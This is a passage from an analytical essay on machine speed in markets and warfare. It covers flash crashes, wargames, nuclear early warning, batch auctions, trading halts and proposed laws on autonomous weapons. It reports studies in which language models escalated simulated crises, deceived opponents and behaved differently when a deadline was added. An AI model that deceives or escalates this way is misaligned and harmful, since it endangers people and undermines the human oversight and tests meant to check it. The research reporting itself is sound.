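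In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed American market rules for these crashes. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, and a special type of order lets traders sweep through several exchanges at once. If this explanation is right, regulators could prevent many of these crashes without slowing traders down.

Feedback between machines may still explain some of the remaining 40 per cent. But most of the 18,520 events probably did not come from such feedback, so the count is not evidence of thousands of smaller versions of the May 2010 flash crash.

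### The argument for a flash war

Paul Scharre warned in Foreign Policy that if fast algorithms can crash a stock market in minutes, fast weapons could start or widen a war just as quickly, and that "a flash war would be downright disastrous".

United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026) gives a more detailed hypothetical example. One country's AI estimates a 70 per cent chance that a rival will attack, and puts the country's forces into a defensive posture. The rival's AI detects the change, classifies it as preparation for an attack and responds. The first system treats this response as confirmation of its forecast. The article, by the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, cites no case in which this has happened.

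Suppose, in this example, that for every step one side raises its readiness, the other side's system raises its own by k steps. A false alarm moves the first side up one step, the second side moves up by k, the first responds with k × k, and so on. If k is 0.5, the responses soon shrink towards zero, and the two sides' combined readiness ends up two steps higher. If k is 1.2, the tenth response is more than six steps, and the responses keep growing.

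Two governments that overreact to each other by letter would eventually reach the same point, because this calculation does not depend on speed. Speed determines whether anyone can interrupt them. If responses come a day apart, ten of them leave more than a week to make a telephone call, but if they come a second apart, they leave about ten seconds. A slow system that overreacts may therefore be safer than a fast one that overreacts, but a fast system that always responds with less than it receives would not start a spiral.

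Designers may not build systems that way. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, points out that an AI built to win battles could treat escalation as the best move each time, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper, co-written by a serving American infantry commander, also argues that human approval is unlikely to help, because an officer with minutes to answer a reported invasion would probably accept whatever the system proposed. However, the paper relies too heavily on the 2010 crash. It calls high-frequency trading the primary driver, whereas the official report named the mutual fund's sale as the main trigger.

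### How far war resembles a market

Trading programs all follow the same rules and receive the same prices almost at once. Two armies have no shared source of data like this, so each side's system has to infer from radar or satellite images what the other is doing, and it may not detect a change in alert level at all. The two systems are therefore less likely to enter a rapid loop of reactions to each other, but more likely to misread each other if they do.

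Markets also have central control, which let the Chicago exchange halt all E-mini trading for five seconds without the traders' consent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that combat has no equivalent. It proposes a treaty under which AI systems on all sides would pause when a measure of escalation rises too quickly, though it admits that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause.

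A third country can sometimes stop two others from escalating. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli jet, and Israel struck Syria's air defences. The exchange ended after Russia intervened, according to The Forge, an Australian military website. People made the decisions at each stage, so the case shows that conflicts can escalate without machine speed and that an outsider needs time to stop them.

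Market losses are partly reversible, unlike the sinking of a ship. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level, although they let many other bad trades stand. Losing a drone, however, is closer to losing money. The Forge describes wargames and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in which military professionals retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. But it also argues that smaller losses tempt leaders to take more risks, and gives the Iranian drone as an example.

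The number of players also differs. A market has thousands, most of them anonymous, and nobody can ask them all to stop selling, whereas two governments usually know whom they are fighting and can talk. But some traders will buy when the price gets low enough, and their buying eventually ends the fall. War has no similar built-in limit, because damage to one side may make it give up but may also make it hit back harder.

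Physical delay is the largest difference between trading and war. A contract changes hands in a fraction of a second, whereas aircraft take hours to reach a distant target and ships run out of missiles. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike and called it off less than an hour before it was due. If the weapons had struck immediately, he could not have changed his mind. Cyberattacks and radio jamming involve much less delay, as do drones and missile defences already close to each other. A flash war is therefore most plausible as a sudden clash between forces already in contact, or on computer networks. It would usually need new orders from people to become a larger war, and they might give those orders because they believed the other side had attacked on purpose.

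Nobody has publicly documented a flash war, even a small one. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) knew of no war that began by accident, and found that accidents had often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. That record comes almost entirely from a time when people made the decisions, so it is only limited reassurance about machines. Researchers have observed mutual acceleration among trading firms but have only inferred it for armed forces. Armies have visibly copied one another's equipment, as Russia and Ukraine did with drones on fibre-optic cables, but that is a race to adopt technology, not to react faster.

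### RAND's wargame

Without real cases, researchers have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes one run by RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the government. Human players acted out a future crisis in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies. Both sides had autonomous weapons, and the players could adjust how freely these weapons acted.

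The speed of these weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also tried to show resolve, as in a game of chicken, by setting their weapons to act more freely. But a machine on the other side may detect only a more threatening force. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, particularly those meant to calm a crisis.

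The machines in this game were imaginary, so they behaved as the people running it expected. The game can help planners find ways a crisis could go wrong that they had overlooked, but a single game cannot show how likely any of them is.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can use language models to simulate a crisis many times, with software making the choices. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight countries in an invented world. On each day of a simulated two-week period, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a quiet world, one with an invasion under way and one just after a cyberattack.

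All five models escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, and tended to get into arms races. They rarely used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, which would not be a sensible choice for military command.

The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison by giving the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and to 214 national security experts working in teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. When a model simulated a team discussion, the simulated team members agreed with one another far too readily. Telling the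 model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

This last result is a reason to be cautious about using models in place of people in wargames, because a real team of pacifists would presumably have behaved differently.

Newer models reason better but still escalate conflicts in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what their opponent believed. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. No model chose to give in, though some reduced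 the level of violence.

Payne's results come closer to the fifth premise than the earlier results do, because each model faced a capable opponent and often responded in kind. Payne also found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated much further when it knew which turn would be the last. A model that passes a safety test with no deadline could therefore fail the same test when a deadline is added.

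But in all these games the models took turns, so each could finish its reasoning before the other moved, even when a deadline limited the number of turns. None of the experiments tested whether a faster system forces its opponent to think less, which is the mechanism the argument depends on. Researchers could test this by letting two models act at any time and penalising them for the time they spend reasoning.

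Scenarios also shape the results. A game that opens with a nuclear crisis and offers many ways to attack encourages a model to use them, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory may imitate the leaders in such stories. The model also faces no consequences if a city is destroyed. These studies can compare models under the same conditions, or show that changing the wording slightly or adding a deadline alters a model's advice. The proportion of games that end in nuclear war is not an estimate of the chance that a real crisis would end that way, even if a government used the same model, because officials would also choose what to ask it and whether to follow its advice.

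### Nuclear warning

A nuclear missile fired between Russia and the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half that. Detecting the launch, checking it and reaching the head of state takes up some of that time, so a leader may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the enemy's missiles land. As with missiles fired at ships, the time pressure comes from the weapon's speed, not from an automated rival.

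In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether Soviet satellites were right when they reported first one American missile and then four more. He doubted the report partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and partly because he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar later showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

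An example with invented numbers shows why Petrov's background knowledge mattered so much. Suppose a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If relations are so bad that the chance is one in 1,000, an alarm is as likely to be real as false. Petrov's alarm came at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. A program that used only the satellite data could not have taken any of this into account.

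More time helps mainly because it allows different evidence to arrive. Satellites can detect a launch almost at once, but ground radar can't detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon. If the radar gives false alarms as rarely as the satellites do, and for unrelated reasons, both systems will be wrong on the same day only about once in a million days. In the calm period, an alarm from both is about as likely to be real as false, whereas an alarm from the satellites alone is almost certainly false. A leader who has to decide before the missiles could appear on radar doesn't have this second check.

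Horowitz and colleagues argue that well-designed software could process warnings and pass on orders faster, leaving leaders more of the half-hour to think. If software cut the time needed to assemble a report from five minutes to two, the leader could wait three minutes longer for the radar. Nuclear forces have used simpler, rule-based automation for decades. But Horowitz and colleagues want machine learning kept away from such decisions because it could fail in unexpected ways. They also warn that officials might trust a warning system they do not understand over their own judgement.

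The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system it built in the 1980s to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once switched on, if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, told Nicholas Thompson of Wired in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) that it was partly meant to restrain his own side. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was false. Fear of fast American missiles led to more automation, as the argument predicts, but the automation may have given Soviet leaders more time.

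It would have done so only if they trusted it, and it brought a new danger, since a fault could have handed the decision to junior officers during a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to be most willing to accept such risks if they fear they could not strike back after a first attack. A country with submarines that nobody can find has much less reason to hurry, because it can still respond after an attack. AI that could find those submarines, or missile launchers hidden on land, by searching sensor data would remove this protection. It could shorten a rival's decision time from half a day to a few minutes without making any decision about nuclear weapons itself.

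## Rules that preserve time for judgement

Perimeter's builders tried to give leaders more time by adding a machine. Other methods limit machines or their owners, and a competitor will accept such limits only if it can slow down without losing. In the basic version of the automation game, a side that deliberates against an automated rival gets nothing, so restraint by one side is not enough.

A rule can change this by removing the benefit of a small lead. It can also stop the action once something goes wrong, so that people can find out what happened, or require a person to decide before a machine acts. Stock markets mostly don't require a person to approve each trade, whereas most proposed rules for weapons would require some form of human approval.

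### Trading in batches

In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price, regardless of which arrived first.

In the earlier example, a share's price jumps to £10.05 on another exchange while a market maker is still offering 200 shares at £10.01. A rival reacts 50 microseconds sooner than the market maker. On an ordinary exchange, the rival buys all 200 shares before the cancellation arrives. In a batch auction, both messages will almost always arrive before the interval ends, so the market maker withdraws the offer in time. The rival's lead matters only if the interval ends between the two messages. With a gap of 50 microseconds and an interval of 100,000 microseconds, that happens about once in 2,000 times.

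Now suppose the market maker fails to cancel at all, and the exchange holds these orders when the interval ends.

| Order | Shares | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 300 | £10.05 or less |
| Buy | 200 | £10.04 or less |
| Buy | 400 | £10.02 or less |
| Sell (the stale offer) | 200 | £10.01 or more |
| Sell | 300 | £10.04 or more |
| Sell | 500 | £10.06 or more |

At £10.04, buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 500, so all trades happen at that price. The market maker loses 1p a share on the stale offer instead of 4p, because the buyers had to outbid each other and gained nothing by arriving first.

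Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs in London by 17 per cent, assuming that market makers passed on the whole saving. Profits from races came to 0.53 basis points of the value of all trading outside races, or £53 on every £1 million, and the average cost of trading was just over 3 basis points. In a laboratory comparison by Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas (2020), participants in batch auctions spent less on speed and sniped less than participants in continuous trading.

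Real exchanges have been less keen on batch auctions. Cboe Europe has run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second since 2015, but alongside continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Exchanges sell fast connections, so they have a financial reason to keep speed valuable, and an exchange that adopted batches when others did not might lose business to them.

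A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to judge anything. But a firm in a batch auction could spend a fifth of that time having its software check an order for errors and lose almost nothing, whereas in a continuous market the same check would make it lose nearly every race.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which takes 350 microseconds. During that time, its own computers can detect that prices have moved elsewhere and adjust orders that automatically follow the market price. By the time a sniper's order arrives, the stale price has gone. The delay protects only orders that the exchange reprices itself, because a market maker's ordinary cancellation has to go through the same coil.

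Other designs delay only traders who want to accept an existing offer, which gives market makers time to cancel their offers. In the laboratory market described earlier, a one-sided delay reduced spending on speed, while an equal delay for everyone did not. But a one-sided delay also lets market makers advertise prices they will withdraw as soon as anyone tries to trade. In 2020, the SEC rejected a four-millisecond one-sided delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange because Cboe had not shown that the delay treated traders fairly.

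Evidence from Canada is mixed. In 2015 the TSX Alpha exchange introduced a one-sided delay of one to three milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen and colleagues, found that the delay raised trading costs in the rest of the market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), a Bank of Canada study, found no evidence that it affected costs across the market. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

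### Halts that calm a market and halts that don't

Trading halts leave the race alone until prices move too far. The main American thresholds are as follows.

| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| It falls 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| It falls 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
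| A large company's share reaches a limit 5% above or below its average price over the last five minutes | No trades outside the limit, and a five-minute pause if the price stays there for 15 seconds |

The 7 and 13 per cent halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., and smaller companies and very cheap shares have wider limits. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to phone each other, check whether a price is an error and find money to buy with. In the 2010 crash, prices steadied just after a pause of only five seconds.

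The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before the index reached the threshold. However, the exchanges were partly judging their own rule. The halts also did not stop the falls, and the index closed 12 per cent down on 16 March.

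China had a much worse experience. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The market hit both limits that day, and again on 7 January within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Anyone who expected a halt had a reason to sell before it, and because the limits were only two percentage points apart, this selling could quickly set off the second halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model how an approaching halt can make prices fall faster. Chinese shares continued to fall that month after the rule was suspended, so the rule was not the only cause of the fall.

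Halting trading in one share can also disrupt trading in funds that hold it. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were funds that own a basket of shares, and traders could not easily value a fund while trading in some of its holdings was paused. Some funds briefly fell by more than 30 per cent, although the shares they owned had fallen much less.

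### Controls on a firm's own orders

Regulators also make firms responsible for stopping their own software. Since 2011 an American rule has required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed set limits or look like mistakes. After Knight Capital lost control of its router, the SEC punished it for breaking this rule. European rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once and to have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

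Such controls can prevent most of the harm even when they work imperfectly. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's software blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up window containing hundreds of warnings, most of them out of view, and the rest of the order went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. The automatic block did more good than asking the trader to confirm the order, because the trader could dismiss the warnings without reading them.

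### Releasing updates in stages

A software company can limit its updates in a similar way by sending each one to a few machines first. The update goes to a larger group if those machines keep working, and the release stops automatically if they begin to crash.

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers. Had the company first sent it to one machine in a thousand and waited 15 minutes, it would have crashed about 8,500. Adding stages of 1 and 10 per cent, each followed by another 15-minute wait, would have delayed protection for the last customers by 45 minutes. That delay does little harm on most days but a lot during a fast-spreading attack, so a company needs a faster channel for emergencies and somebody with the authority to decide when to use it.

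Automatic rollback returns a machine to the last software version that worked. The machine must be able to do this by itself, without downloading anything. Many phones therefore keep two copies of their operating system and go back to the old copy if the new one fails to start. Since 2025 Microsoft has also offered a way for Windows computers to fetch a repair from a separate recovery system when they cannot start.

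Both methods miss faults that take longer to appear than the wait between stages. Rollback also brings back any flaw the update was supposed to fix, and it does not recover data the faulty version destroyed. Still, a security company can adopt both methods without waiting for attackers to slow down, and many customers wanted them after July 2024.

### What Congress has proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into law. The draft keeps Directive 3000.09's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would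 collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

These records could matter as much as the rules about judgement. The Pentagon could not tell reporters whether it had used AI in particular strikes, and records of target selection would at least let it check. Records of near misses would also give reviewers some of the feedback that air-defence crews lack.

The draft bans the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). This ban is weak because nobody has defined "appropriate". The ban on automating any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon is much clearer, but it does not cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to forbid that in a separate bill.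 The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

A week before the committee finished, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and two similar organisations had asked for a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The Senate text partly provides for the information, but none of the provisions described above guarantees the time.

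Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House on 17 July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for every intentionally lethal use of such weapons. Because of the "or", a person who only watches would probably satisfy this requirement. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI.

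This second requirement is closer to a real check, though its value depends on the source of the evidence. A planner who compared Maven's recommendation of the Minab site with the outdated target database would have found that they agreed. The rule would work better if it also required the evidence to be recent and independent of the software's sources.

Maven raises another difficulty because it helps people choose targets but is not itself a weapon. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would make the Pentagon set rules for software that plans operations, develops targets or recommends attacks, including systems like Maven. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

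None of this appears to be law yet. In July the Senate withdrew a motion to start debating a defence bill for 2027, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and their leaders could drop any of these provisions. The Beyer bill does not appear to have had a vote of its own.

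### When a required approval costs lives

Suppose four missiles will reach a ship within 30 seconds, and an officer needs ten seconds to judge each one. If the law requires approval for every shot, the crew can fire at only three. The Beyer bill exempts missile defence, presumably for this reason. But soldiers attacked by a swarm of drones may face the same problem, and a drone of their own that has lost its radio link cannot receive permission to hit the artillery shelling them. If the best planning software makes fewer mistakes than tired officers, requiring officers to do the planning could also kill more civilians.

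The opposite failure is an approval that changes nothing. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would have satisfied a law requiring a human in the loop. Such a law may even do harm, because commanders can cite a signature as proof of control.

These are strong objections to a single rule for every weapon, but they apply to different situations. An incoming missile is usually easy to recognise and leaves no time for review. There is plenty of time to review a building on a target list, and the main danger is that it is no longer what the list says it is. A law could allow automatic fire at missiles and still require recent, independent evidence for every building.

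Such checks need not take many people. The campaign against Iran hit about 340 targets a day on average. If each took half an hour to check, that would be 170 hours, or 22 people on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 63 people, but planners could have checked many of those targets before the war. The half-hour figure is invented, and some targets would take far longer, but even ten times as many reviewers would be a small number for a force of that size.

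*Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported that William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but worries that restrictions will stay in place after better AI has made them unnecessary. Congress could address this worry with rules that expire, like the five-year requirement in the Beyer bill. The incident records in the Senate text would help Congress decide whether to renew such a rule.

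### Promises between states

An American law binds only American forces, so it cannot by itself reassure a general who fears a faster enemy. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together.

The promise is narrow and has no means of enforcement. It does not mention the software that detects an attack or advises a leader how to respond, although a false warning could distort a decision even if a person formally makes it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to involve humans in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was probably easy for Biden and Xi to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, but agreement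 is harder where armies see an advantage in automation.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. In December 2025 the treaty's expert group was working from a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025)), wording about as flexible as the Pentagon's. By September 2026 the draft listed several parts of human control, including limits on how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes, a guarantee that only a person can change its mission, and a way to switch it off. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to keep these parts.

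Limits on how long a weapon may operate and how many attacks it may make would do more to preserve human judgement than an off switch. A weapon limited to three attacks in an hour cannot continue without a new decision from a person, even if nobody was watching it closely.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Armies may therefore interpret a text differently even when everyone accepts it.

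In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, which it could do because the treaty works by consensus. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to two European diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. Experts will work on an instrument, which may be binding or optional, and report in 2028.

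### A referee and a hidden setting

An exchange can enforce a batch auction because every order passes through its computers. It can refuse an order, cancel a trade or expel a firm, and a regulator can fine the firm as well. Trading firms therefore don't have to trust their rivals to wait a tenth of a second. But whoever enforces the rule needs authority over all the competing exchanges, because a single exchange that slows down may only lose customers.

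States have nobody in that position. Under a consensus rule, a country that expects to lose from a limit can block it, and a country that signs can still cheat. Rivals therefore accept arms limits more readily when they can check each other's compliance. Cold War treaties limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count and satellites could often photograph.

Autonomy is much harder to count. A drone that needs its pilot's permission to attack may look exactly like one that does not, because the difference is a software setting. Its owner could show inspectors that the drone waits for permission, then change the setting that evening. Reading the software would reveal little about the version the army installs in a war, and governments are unlikely to let inspectors read it anyway. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey said in September that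 nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

Tamper-evident records might show that a button was pressed before each strike, but not whether a person or a program pressed it, or whether the person had looked at the evidence. Numbers of weapons are easier to verify, as are physical features such as a long-range drone's lack of a radio receiver. Small armed groups would escape even these checks. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build.

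### Needing less speed

A country can reduce its need to hurry without anyone else's agreement. Suppose it keeps 60 fighter aircraft at one base, and its enemy can destroy two bases in a surprise attack. If a warning comes, the commander has minutes to launch the aircraft or risk losing them all. If the country spreads them evenly over six bases, it loses at most 20 and still has 40. The commander can then wait for a second radar or a telephone call to confirm the warning, because waiting no longer risks the whole force.

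Concrete shelters and buried cables work in the same way, by reducing what an attacker can destroy by striking first. With the earlier model's numbers, a country does better to deliberate than to automate if these measures let it keep 30 per cent of the prize against an automated rival. Neither side has to inspect the other's software for this to work.

Reserves also give people more time to decide. A country with few interceptors has a reason to attack enemy launchers early, before it runs out, whereas one with large stocks can withstand several waves of attack and take longer to choose its targets. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* found that American operations in 2026 had exposed the "insufficient depth" of the country's munitions stocks. The committee was concerned with production and readiness, but larger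 stocks could also give commanders more time. Offline backups and spare laptops can do the same for a company, because if it can rebuild its network in a day, it has less reason to let software shut down a factory on weak evidence.

These measures cost money and have side effects. Six bases need more guards, mechanics and spare parts than one. If an attack cuts their communications, local officers may have to act alone, so dispersal can preserve time for a decision but leave that decision to someone more junior. Moving aircraft during a crisis can also look like preparation for an attack, so it is better to spread them out in peacetime. Stocks of interceptors can make a rival feel less safe if it suspects that their owner plans to strike first and use them against the retaliation. Shelters and backups carry less of that risk because they are of little use to an attacker until its target retaliates.
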